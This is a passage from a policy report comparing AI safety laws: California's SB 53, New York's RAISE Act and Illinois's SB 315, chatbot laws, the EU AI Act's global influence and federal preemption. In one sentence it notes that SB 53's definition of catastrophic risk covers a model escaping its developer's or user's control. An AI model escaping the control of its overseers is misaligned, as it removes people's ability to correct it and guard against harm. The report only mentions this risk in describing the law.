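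Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53. An analysis by the California Legislature lists three advocacy groups as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The new bill left out the shutdown requirement and the duties on computing providers. Legislators added compulsory outside evaluation in July 2025 and removed it before the final version. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom signed that version in September and called it a blueprint for other states.

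SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, publish and follow their own frameworks for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only risks to which a model contributes by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

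The new law did not fix the problem that Newsom gave as his reason for the veto. It has the same $10^{26}$ threshold and puts its heaviest duties on the richest developers, so a small but dangerous model would still fall outside it. The legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that such models may need further legislation. The more important change was probably that the duties were much lighter.

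New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law, and used a different test for which models were covered. The act covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). It also covered cheaper models made by distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, if the computing cost more than $5 million. CSIS thinks this category was probably a response to DeepSeek-R1, a cheap but capable Chinese model released in January 2025. Earlier drafts went further, requiring audits and protecting whistleblowers.

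Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it to be nearly identical to California's law. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, call this a rapid "Sacramento effect". The amendment repealed and replaced the 2025 text, and the new text has no separate category for distilled models. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York kept some provisions of its own, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents and a new oversight office in its Department of Financial Services.

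The Illinois General Assembly had several AI bills to choose from in 2026. *SB3312* included more of California's additional provisions, including a regular review of definitions. *SB3444* would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided they published safety plans. *HB4705* combined frontier safety with child protection. The legislature passed SB 315, by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The Daily Herald reported him saying that Congress ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to.

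SB 315 takes its whistleblower protection from California and its 72-hour deadline, registration and fines from New York. It adds a yearly audit from 2028. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer cannot tie payment to the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must describe any serious failure to comply. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report. The audit checks whether the developer complied with the act, including by following its own framework. The auditor does not have to test the model, so a developer could pass by carefully following a weak framework. Qualified auditors may also be scarce. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, and that AI safety researchers may have no experience with formal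 audits.

The table draws on that law firm's comparison and the text of the three laws, taken from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
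| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
| Models covered | Over $10^{26}$ operations | Same | Same |
| "Large" developer | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Large developers publish it, follow it and review it yearly | Same | Same |
| Public report with each new model | All frontier developers, with risk summaries from large ones | Same | Same, with the summaries in machine-readable form |
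| Risks from the company's own internal use | Large developers send the state a summary every three months | Same | Same |
| Serious incidents | Report in 15 days | Report in 72 hours | Report in 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | Tell an authority in 24 hours | Same | Same |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None | Yes |
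| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |

The three frontier laws share detailed wording as well as a general plan. Their definitions of catastrophic risk begin with about sixty words before the list, and these differ only in how the numbers are written. All three laws give the same ten topics that a safety framework must cover, in the same order. Studies of AI bills up to 2025 found that states seldom copied one another's text, and that most of the copied text was definitions. The frontier laws are an exception, because these states copied the duties as well.

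Connecticut's SB 5 adopted only the package's protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers and does not require risk assessments, incident reports or audits. In Massachusetts, bill S 2630 reproduces California's text, according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, and adds a fund to support AI businesses, according to BillTrack50. In the House, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562* proposed the same law under the same name, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. On 23 July 2026 the Senate passed an economic package with safeguards against AI catastrophes, described in the Massachusetts Senate's *Economic Development Bill* (2026), though a Senate vote alone does not make it law. Frontier bills in Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah had not passed by July.

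### Companion chatbots

Gluck and colleagues found that no state enacted a law specifically about chatbots in 2024, but five did in 2025. Two of the five, in California and New York, dealt with companion chatbots. California's SB 243 requires the bot to remind minors every three hours that it is artificial. New York's law bars companies from offering an AI companion without a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and directing the user to crisis services. Both states acted after parents sued Character.AI, which runs a companion service. In the best-known case, a Florida mother alleged that its chatbot had encouraged her teenage son to take his own life.

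In 2026 state legislators introduced more than 100 bills on the subject, and 14 had become law by July, in both Republican-led and Democratic-led states. The parties agreed more on the subject than on the bills themselves, since Babwah Brennen finds that the share of all AI laws with sponsors from both parties hardly changed, from 32% in 2025 to 31% in 2026.

Republican-backed bills tend to include tougher age checks, which affect adults too. A company can warn every user that a bot is artificial without knowing anything about them, but it has to check everyone's age to give teenagers a different version. The partisan divide is not strict. Michigan's SB 760, which would require age checks and limit the features available to children, passed a Democratic-controlled Senate. Democratic-led California has considered requiring risk assessments before release, and two bills on chatbots and children's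 safety each passed one chamber there in May, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

Some states have moved from requiring disclosure to banning certain uses of AI. In 2025 Maine only required businesses to tell customers when they were talking to AI. In 2026 it banned therapy chatbots, and Missouri's legislature sent a similar ban to its governor.

R Street complains that each chatbot law has its own definitions and compliance rules. If so, the chatbot laws share core duties but define the product differently, the reverse of Colorado's law, whose terms other states borrowed without its duties. A company could then know roughly what every state requires of a companion chatbot and still have to check, state by state, whether its product counts as one.

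### Why the narrow laws spread and the broad one failed

Learning from results explains very little, because there were hardly any results. Colorado's act never took effect. California's frontier law had applied for less than five months when the Illinois legislature voted, and California's first official summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027. Legislators could, however, learn what a governor would sign and what might bring a lawsuit. Wiener, for example, came back with lighter duties after Newsom's veto. CSIS describes the states as laboratories of democracy in which strict bills failed and moderate ones passed, but so far the states have tested only what can pass. Nobody knows yet whether the surviving laws make a catastrophe less likely. CSIS calls the measures these laws share a minimum that the various interests could accept.

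Industry had more influence. Developers fought the strict frontier bills, and the duties that survived were close to what they already did. According to the findings in SB 53, the major developers had been publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic had also published a proposed framework and recommended it to legislators. Engine reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill after opposing earlier bills of this kind. These laws also bind very few companies directly. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above $10^{26}$ operations in May 2026, all from xAI or OpenAI. The true number is probably higher, since developers do not always disclose their computing use. Colorado's act would have reached employers, insurers and hospitals as well as software companies, so many more businesses had a reason to oppose it.

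Lobbying does not explain Illinois's audits, however. The California and New York bills had lost their audit requirements, in New York's case after fierce opposition, yet OpenAI supported the Illinois bill that included them. Perhaps developers preferred one strict version of a familiar law to a series of unfamiliar ones. OpenAI described the approach as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set the standard for the whole country. Engine worries that rules written for the largest developers will also affect the small companies that build on their models.

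Federal policy gave chatbot bills an advantage. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, President Trump said the federal government should leave state child safety rules alone, and most chatbot laws can be defended as child safety rules. Babwah Brennen thinks the order may have encouraged legislators to focus on the exempt topics, but that chatbots would have attracted attention anyway. The lawsuits and the first two companion laws came before the order, which supports his second point.

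The order also came too late to have caused the broad family's decline, because Virginia's veto and the defeat of Connecticut's bill came earlier in 2025. It may have hastened the end of Colorado's broad law, where the Justice Department joined the lawsuit. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, credits the order with narrowing or reversing laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas. Texas is a doubtful example, since its legislature passed HB 149 before the order and had no regular session in 2026.

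Some legislators seem to have tried to use the exemption for child safety. Frontier bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah required developers to publish plans for protecting children, and R Street sees combining frontier rules with child safety as a way around the order. If the exemption had been decisive, these bills should have done better than ordinary frontier bills. None had passed by July, while Illinois enacted a frontier law that requires no such plan.

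The most useful evidence comes from comparing bills that failed with later versions that passed in the same state. California's SB 53 kept SB 1047's computing threshold and focus on catastrophes but reduced its duties. In 2026, Colorado kept its list of important decisions and removed the exemption for small businesses, but reduced the duties. This suggests that the broad family failed more because of what it required in each field than because it covered many fields. A duty to prevent discrimination requires a company to decide which differences between groups are unfair and answer for the results, while a duty of notice only requires it to send the notice. It is also easier to agree that a chatbot should respond to a suicidal teenager than to agree on a definition of algorithmic discrimination.

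The comparison is imperfect because Colorado's legislators faced a lawsuit as well as complaints about the duties. Strict laws can also pass, and Tennessee made some kinds of chatbot training a felony. But lighter duties explain more of the record than the other factors do, since they fit the chatbot laws, the frontier laws and the one broad law that survived.

The George Washington University commentary describes the frontier laws as an apparently intentional set, with transparency from California, incident reporting and an oversight office from New York, and audits from Illinois. It also predicts that many developers will follow the strictest version everywhere, much as global companies did with the EU's privacy regulation. The shared text does show that drafters worked from one another's laws. The division of labour is less convincing, because California's law already required incident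 reports, and a bill in the same Illinois session as SB 315 would have protected developers from lawsuits.

CSIS's simpler explanation is that the same people and companies took part in each debate. Key state legislators coordinated with one another, and Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI commented on bill after bill. Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani co-wrote the AI policy report that Newsom commissioned after his veto, and also helped lead work on the EU's voluntary code for AI models.

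R Street considers the same spread harmful. With the American Consumer Institute, it ranked the ten state AI policies it considers worst and put rules on algorithmic discrimination at the top. It argues that frightened legislators copy bad ideas and then regret them, and that catastrophic risks should be left to federal officials who have security clearances. Its account of regret fits Colorado well, since the governor had doubts on the day he signed. Its warning that algorithmic-discrimination bills "continue to spread" has held up badly, because it was counting proposals and most of them died. Florida's "AI Bill of Rights", another of its examples, passed the state's Senate and then failed in the House. R Street does want some AI laws to spread, since it recommends model bills from the conservative group ALEC. One is a "right to compute" law, which limits a state's power to restrict AI.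 Montana has passed such a law, and at least four other states have considered one.

Legislators who copy the frontier template can now choose between two versions. Massachusetts's S 2630 would require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Michigan's HB 4668 would require an outside auditor, as Illinois does.

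## How AI rules spread between countries

Countries have less in common than neighbouring American states, which share a language, much of their law and many lobbyists, but rules can still spread between countries through trade. The law professor Anu Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, calls this the Brussels effect when the EU is the source, and distinguishes two forms. In the de facto form, companies follow EU rules worldwide because making separate products would cost more. In the de jure form, other governments adopt laws modelled on the EU's.

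Data protection is the standard example of companies applying one jurisdiction's rules abroad and of other governments copying those rules. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, cite a finding that 58% of popular websites let American users delete their data and take it elsewhere, two rights from the EU's privacy regulation. They also count six countries, including Japan and Argentina, that had adopted similar rules.

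Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, distinguishes both forms from the direct reach of EU law. The AI Act applies to foreign companies if people use their systems in the EU, so a Californian company that follows it for German customers is only obeying the law. The de facto effect begins when the company gives customers in Texas the same version.

### When companies follow EU rules everywhere

Bradford lists five conditions for companies to follow one jurisdiction's rules worldwide. The jurisdiction needs a large consumer market, regulators with the capacity to enforce rules, and the political will to make those rules strict. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move elsewhere, such as consumers rather than capital, and production must be hard to divide between markets. Bradford gives the last condition the most weight because it explains why a company may follow EU rules worldwide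 in one field and only in Europe in another.

For AI, whether the last condition holds depends on the rule. A developer can easily show a chat warning only to Europeans, but to follow a training rule only in Europe it would have to build a second system, as the chatbot company would under Tennessee's law. A company will sell its EU version everywhere if running two versions costs more than it would lose by following EU rules where they don't apply.

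In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, Siegmann and Anderljung used this reasoning to forecast that companies would apply EU rules abroad for some high-risk systems, such as medical devices and software for managing workers. They thought this less likely for credit scoring, where markets are regional, and expected warning notices to have only a weak effect. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* agreed that the act would affect AI systems abroad and inspire similar laws, but expected only a limited Brussels effect.

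Neither forecast has been fully tested. The EU has postponed the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027 because the standards and tools for meeting them were not ready (Haggard and McKinney 2026, *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia*). The delay is also evidence against the EU meeting Bradford's condition of regulatory capacity.

The best evidence so far is a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies, described in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026). Only 13% had a formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53% cited the EU act, and 47% of the companies citing it had their headquarters outside the EU, which is about 96 companies, or 3% of the sample. Hajdari writes that these companies have no legal obligation to follow the act, but many probably do have one, since the act covers any company whose AI people use in the EU.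 Citing the act also doesn't show that a company has changed its products. Only 12.4% of all the companies required a person to review individual AI decisions. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026) argues that the real test is whether people can challenge harmful outcomes.

The EU's rules on general-purpose models, which it did not postpone, fit the theory better. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so a safety evaluation done for the EU also covers the model Americans use. According to Hajdari, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have aligned with parts of the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models to keep their access to the European market. But the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so it is hard to tell how much difference the EU made.

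### What other governments borrowed

Siegmann and Anderljung expected other governments to copy the EU partly through learning and imitation, and considered coercion through trade conditions implausible for AI. They wrote that the EU may also promote its rules in international bodies, and that companies that already comply may lobby for the same rules at home so that local rivals bear the same costs. They found only one earlier EU rule, an environmental management scheme, that had spread through lobbying by companies. JCMS Blog's *Reconceptualizing the Brussels Effect amidst the looming tech oligarchy* describes a variant in which companies lobby abroad for rules that look like the EU's but are weaker.

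They expected copying mainly in countries that trade heavily with the EU, and thought China was more likely to copy than the US federal government. So far there are few close copies of the EU's AI Act. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, reports that Norway is incorporating the act into its own law, but Norway belongs to the EU's single market and had less choice than most countries. Peru has two AI laws that echo the act. Switzerland rejected it in favour of smaller changes to existing laws, and Britain, Australia and Singapore also chose lighter approaches. CEPA suggests that the act is too complex to copy easily and makes companies pay for compliance before they can launch anything. China wrote its own rules for AI-generated content. Haggard and McKinney think other countries will not copy these rules because they suit a different political system.

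The table compares five countries' laws and bills with the EU act, which bans some uses of AI, places heavy duties on high-risk ones and allows fines of a share of a company's worldwide revenue. The starting date of Vietnam's law comes from Arab News' *Brave new world* (2026), and the status of the Brazilian and Canadian bills, as of May 2026, comes from AI Governance Handbook's *International Regulation*.

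| Law or bill | What it has in common with the EU act | What it leaves out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Extra duties in listed sensitive fields, labels on AI-generated content, safety duties for the most powerful models | Bans, compulsory outside audits, fines tied to revenue | In force since 22 January 2026 |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | Little beyond a national framework for AI | Binding duties on developers | Passed May 2025; national plan adopted that December |
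| Vietnam, AI law | Risk levels, with the heaviest duties at the top | A separate level for banned systems | In force since 1 March 2026 |
| Brazil, PL 2338 | Risk levels, including one for excessive risk | Some high-risk duties, which senators weakened after industry objections | Passed the Senate in late 2024; still pending in May 2026 |
| Canada, Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Duties for "high-impact" systems | A list of those systems, which it left to later regulations | Lapsed with Bill C-27 in 2025 |

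South Korea's law is the most useful test of how AI rules spread, because it is in force, binding and broad. Eichen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act* places it in a line of risk-based laws that starts with the EU's and Colorado's. Under the Korean law, companies should try to assess how a high-impact system affects people's basic rights, and can reuse an assessment they made for the EU. But the EU puts most duties on the company that supplies a system, while Korea splits them between the developer and the business that uses the system to serve customers.

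Korea's rules for the most powerful models look more American. They start at $10^{26}$ training operations, the figure in California's law, while the EU's strictest duties start at a tenth of that. To be covered, a model must also be state of the art and able to cause widespread harm. Developers have to report serious incidents to the science ministry within 24 hours. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reports that Korean officials call the rules a world first. Korea may be the first country to put such duties in a national law of its own, but California's law took effect three weeks earlier.

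The Korean government is still working out what the law means and has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 dealt with public purchases of AI and support for vulnerable groups, while companies were still asking which systems count as high-impact (이데일리, *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는*, 2026). Members of the National Assembly proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous four-year term. In November a presidential committee told ministries to amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones (김, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, 2026).

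### The OECD's definition of an AI system

The text that has spread furthest came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, rather than from the EU. In 2019 the OECD agreed on non-binding AI principles that included a definition of an AI system, which it revised in November 2023. The table traces the definition's wording through both versions and into two laws. The 2019 text comes from Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, the 2023 text from CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence*, and the English translation of the Korean law from CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*.

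| | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit | "Given" |
| What the system does | Makes outputs | Infers how to generate outputs | Infers how to generate outputs | Infers results |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus content | The same, plus content | Predictions, recommendations, decisions |
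| Environment affected | Real or virtual | Physical or virtual | Physical or virtual | Real and virtual |
| Other traits | Autonomy | Autonomy, adaptiveness | Autonomy, adaptiveness | Autonomy, adaptability |

The OECD's definition no longer requires that people set a system's objectives, because a chatbot acquires its objectives partly by imitating human text and nobody programs them in directly. The OECD added "content" to make clear that the definition covers systems that generate text and images, and replaced "real" with "physical" because virtual environments are real too. It also wanted to keep its wording in line with rules under discussion in the EU and Japan. The EU then used almost the same words in its act, so on this point it followed the OECD.

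Korea's legislature passed its AI law a year after the OECD revised its definition of an AI system in 2023, but the law's definition mixes the 2019 and 2023 versions. It takes "infers" and a form of "adaptiveness" from 2023, while its wording on objectives, outputs and environments is closer to 2019. The drafters probably started from the older text and updated part of it, although translation may account for some of the differences. The definition omits "content" from its outputs, but this does little harm because the law defines generative AI separately.

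The definition also spread to American states. Colorado's 2024 act and California's SB 53 both describe a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, for explicit or implicit objectives. The Brazilian Senate's text is similar. A company that knows whether its software counts as an AI system in one of these places can usually guess the answer in the others, but it can infer little from that about its obligations.

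Suppose a bank with €10 billion in yearly revenue uses software to score loan applicants. In the EU, from December 2027, it will have to assess the effect on applicants' fundamental rights before using the software, and it can face a fine of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or €300 million, for breaching the high-risk rules. In Korea, the same software generally does not count as high-impact if a loan officer with real authority reviews the score and makes the decision. If it does count, the largest fine is 30 million won, about €21,000. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports that the lawyer Kang Ji-won warned that a bank using software it built itself could claim to have no duties because it provides loans, not AI. The bank might then not even tell applicants that a machine had scored them. In Japan, the bank would look to ministry guidance, which is not enforceable.

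### Agreement on frontier developers

Governments agree more closely about the companies that build the most powerful models. CSIS compared nine frameworks up to June 2026 and found that all of them call on developers to assess a model's risks, act to reduce them, and write and publish a safety framework. But six of the nine were American state bills, one of them vetoed and two not yet law. The others were the EU's voluntary code, voluntary commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. The pattern therefore reflects the United States, the EU and the industry more than the world. Korea fits it only partly, because frontier developers there must write similar plans but send them to the ministry. Japan requires nothing comparable.

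The frameworks also differ in which risks the plans must cover and how many models are covered. The EU's code includes risks such as large-scale manipulation, which the American bills leave out. By CSIS's count, about 18 models were large enough to face the EU's strictest duties automatically, compared with three above the American threshold.

CSIS doubts that the Brussels effect explains the agreement. President Biden's 2023 executive order came before the EU finished its rules for these models. The overlap in people and companies that CSIS found among the states also extends to Europe. For example, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported California's vetoed SB 1047 and then led the EU code's work on reducing technical risks.

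Before most of this evidence existed, Crum (2025) proposed an alternative in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* Under experimentalist governance, jurisdictions facing the same uncertain problem try different rules, watch one another's results and copy selectively. Korea's mixture of European structure, American threshold and OECD vocabulary fits this account better than one in which a single dominant jurisdiction exports its rules. As with the American states, countries are not yet watching one another's results, because the EU's high-risk duties have not begun and Korea has promised not to fine anyone yet.

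Brussels has renewed its push for a global AI pact since Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November's midterm elections, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It is also raising the issue in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Bradford expected the EU to turn to negotiation where market pressure did not reach the countries its companies export to. Most of the governments it would negotiate with can already agree on what an AI system is, but they would still have to agree on which models to cover, who may read companies' safety plans and what to do when a company breaks its own plan.

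## Federal preemption and how long it should last

Governments that want other countries to match their AI rules have to bargain or wait for market pressure. The US Congress can override state AI laws, which is called preemption, because the Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed any law preempting state AI laws. Members had proposed barring such laws for ten years and later for three, and President Trump had tried to restrain the states without Congress.

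### How a federal law displaces a state law

A federal statute may name the state laws it displaces, which is called express preemption. It may also contain a savings clause, which protects some state laws. If the statute is silent, courts must infer what Congress intended. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a guide written for members of Congress, describes two ways courts do this.

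Field preemption applies when federal rules cover a subject so thoroughly, or the federal interest in it is so strong, that courts conclude Congress left no room for state rules. Nuclear safety is such a field, so a state's own reactor safety rule is preempted even if it agrees with the federal one. The Supreme Court did, however, let California restrict new nuclear plants for economic reasons. No federal scheme for AI is nearly as thorough as the one for nuclear safety.

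Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law gets in the way of what Congress wanted. The Supreme Court once gave an example of the first kind of conflict: if federal law banned avocados with more than 7% oil and a state banned those with less than 8%, nobody could legally sell an avocado there. The second kind is harder to identify. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the plaintiff argued under state law that a car should have had a driver's airbag. The Court blocked the claim because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), it allowed a similar claim about a seatbelt because regulators had left that choice open only for minor reasons of design and cost.

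The airbag rule was a ceiling, meaning that states could not demand more than federal law did, while the seatbelt rule was a floor, which states could exceed. New York requires the largest AI developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and Congress might choose 15 days, as California did. A developer could obey both laws by reporting within 72 hours, but New York's deadline would survive only if the federal deadline were a floor. If Congress did not say which it meant, a court would have to decide whether 15 days was a considered balance or just a minimum. Judges sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law, but Adkins and colleagues show that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently. Drafters who want stronger state laws to survive should say so in the bill.

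### What Washington has tried

| Measure | Effect on state AI laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 | States could not enforce them for ten years | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1 |
| Trump's order, December 2025 | Federal lawsuits and threats to funding | In effect |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Three-year bar on laws about developing AI models | Discussion draft |
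| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Uniform national standards, to avoid a patchwork | Introduced, since revised |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act | Stronger state laws stand | None passed |

House Republicans put the ten-year moratorium on state AI rules in a budget bill, with no federal rules to replace them. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* attributes the moratorium's defeat to objections from both parties, and from Republican governors, over child safety and states' rights.

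Trump then issued his order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It objects that fifty sets of state rules burden start-ups, that some state laws force models to produce false results, and that some regulate business beyond the state's borders. It cites Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as an example of a law that forces false results.

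A president cannot void a state statute by executive order. Only the Constitution, treaties, acts of Congress and regulations that Congress has authorised can override state law. Trump therefore told officials to use powers they already had. The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" laws and to declare states that have them ineligible for leftover broadband money, as far as federal law allows. He told other agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to their own grants, so that a state might have to promise not to enforce its AI law while it received the money.

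The order also directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that alter a model's "truthful outputs". The second instruction resembles the avocado argument, because a company supposedly cannot both change its outputs as a state requires and avoid deceiving its customers. That argument holds only if correcting an output for bias counts as deception. EPIC, a privacy group, has contested each federal move since the order and argues that agencies cannot erase state AI laws either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

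The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's 2024 AI act, the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law, according to Addicting Info. The department argued that the act violated the Equal Protection Clause, because preventing unequal outcomes would in effect require companies to consider race, sex and religion. It did not argue preemption, since there was no federal AI statute for the act to conflict with. Colorado's replacement law dropped many of the challenged provisions, and in late October the parties were still disputing the rest.

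Elsewhere the threats had produced little visible action by the summer. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report from mid-June, found no indication that the White House had gone to court against a state AI law or withheld money. This finding is hard to reconcile with the Colorado case unless it covers only lawsuits that the government itself started.

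Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It offered federal rules that resemble the states' frontier laws in exchange for the three-year bar. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Obernolte's office describes safety frameworks for developers with over $500 million in revenue, a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million a day. Licensed auditors would check whether a developer's framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it. Illinois requires auditors to check only compliance, so the draft is stricter than any state on this point.

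The bar would cover state laws "specifically" about developing AI models. General laws, common-law claims and laws on the use or deployment of AI would still apply. For the company with a companion chatbot, the bar would probably suspend Tennessee's felony for certain kinds of training, which is the rule most likely to force the company to build a second model. The notices that Washington and Utah require would probably remain.

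The line between development and deployment is less clear for frontier laws, which regulate both. California, for example, requires a public report when a developer releases a new model. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. The text does not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it. The office also said the bill would preempt California's requirement to publish summaries of training data and part of its watermarking law. State attorneys general could enforce the federal standards.

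Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill turned a floor "into a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but thinks its preemption makes it harmful on balance.

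In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with Trahan as a cosponsor. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft, and *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reports that its sponsors still promised to avoid a patchwork of state laws. By December Trahan had revised it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that neither her new version nor the two rival bills would preempt stronger state laws, and calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump would have to sign any bill, and he has asked for preemption.

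### Whether federal pressure has worked

The best available evidence is Babwah Brennen's count of states with new AI laws by 1 July, which fell from 39 in 2025 to 29 in 2026. But ten of the 21 states without a new law in 2026 were still in session, including California. If all ten passed one, the total would reach 39, compared with 46 for the whole of 2025. Up to four states of that seven-state difference could be explained by the four legislatures that hold no regular session in even-numbered years.

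If the threats worked, they should have worked best on Trump's allies and on the states with the most money at stake. Of the states where Republicans hold the governorship and both chambers, 61% had enacted an AI law, compared with 69% of the states where Democrats do. With so few states, that gap could easily be due to chance.

The states without a law had been allotted an average of $921 million in broadband funding, compared with $742 million for the others. One would expect such a gap if the threat had deterred them, but California's share of about $1.9 billion explains much of it. Once California passes a law, as Babwah Brennen expects, the averages become about $874 million for states without a law and $780 million for those with one. (He swaps these two figures, but the earlier averages show which is which.) All these figures are total allotments, while the order threatens only the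 money left over after a state has paid for its networks.

Every state received the order at the same time, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than in 2025. The order may have deterred some governors or made some votes harder to win, but the drop from 39 states to 29 is weak evidence of either.

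### One rule or many

Supporters of a single federal rule first point to the cost of compliance. A start-up with one lawyer cannot keep track of fifty legislatures, and a national company would rather design its product once. But the cost depends on which rules differ. Frontier AI laws put their heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in revenue, so protecting small firms is a poor reason to preempt them. It is a better reason to preempt California's training data law, which covers developers of any size.

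The national-market argument is stronger. A training rule in California can change a product bought by Texans, who cannot vote in California, whereas a rule about notices has no such effect. The June draft's distinction between development and use therefore matches this economic difference fairly well, though courts would struggle with the cases in between.

State experiments, which supporters of separate state rules cite as a benefit, have produced few results so far, and the frontier laws are so alike that there is little to compare. The best test would come from Illinois, which requires outside audits from 2028, while California and New York do not. A three-year federal bar that began in 2027 would stop this test before the first audit, although the draft's own audits would provide a different kind of evidence.

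State laws also protect the country against a bad federal rule. If Congress sets a ceiling that is weak, or one that is sound at first but becomes outdated, no state can correct the mistake. A federal floor keeps this protection but does little to reduce companies' compliance costs, because every state can still add its own rules. A bill that sets a floor, like the December bills, may raise the minimum everywhere without simplifying the patchwork of state laws.

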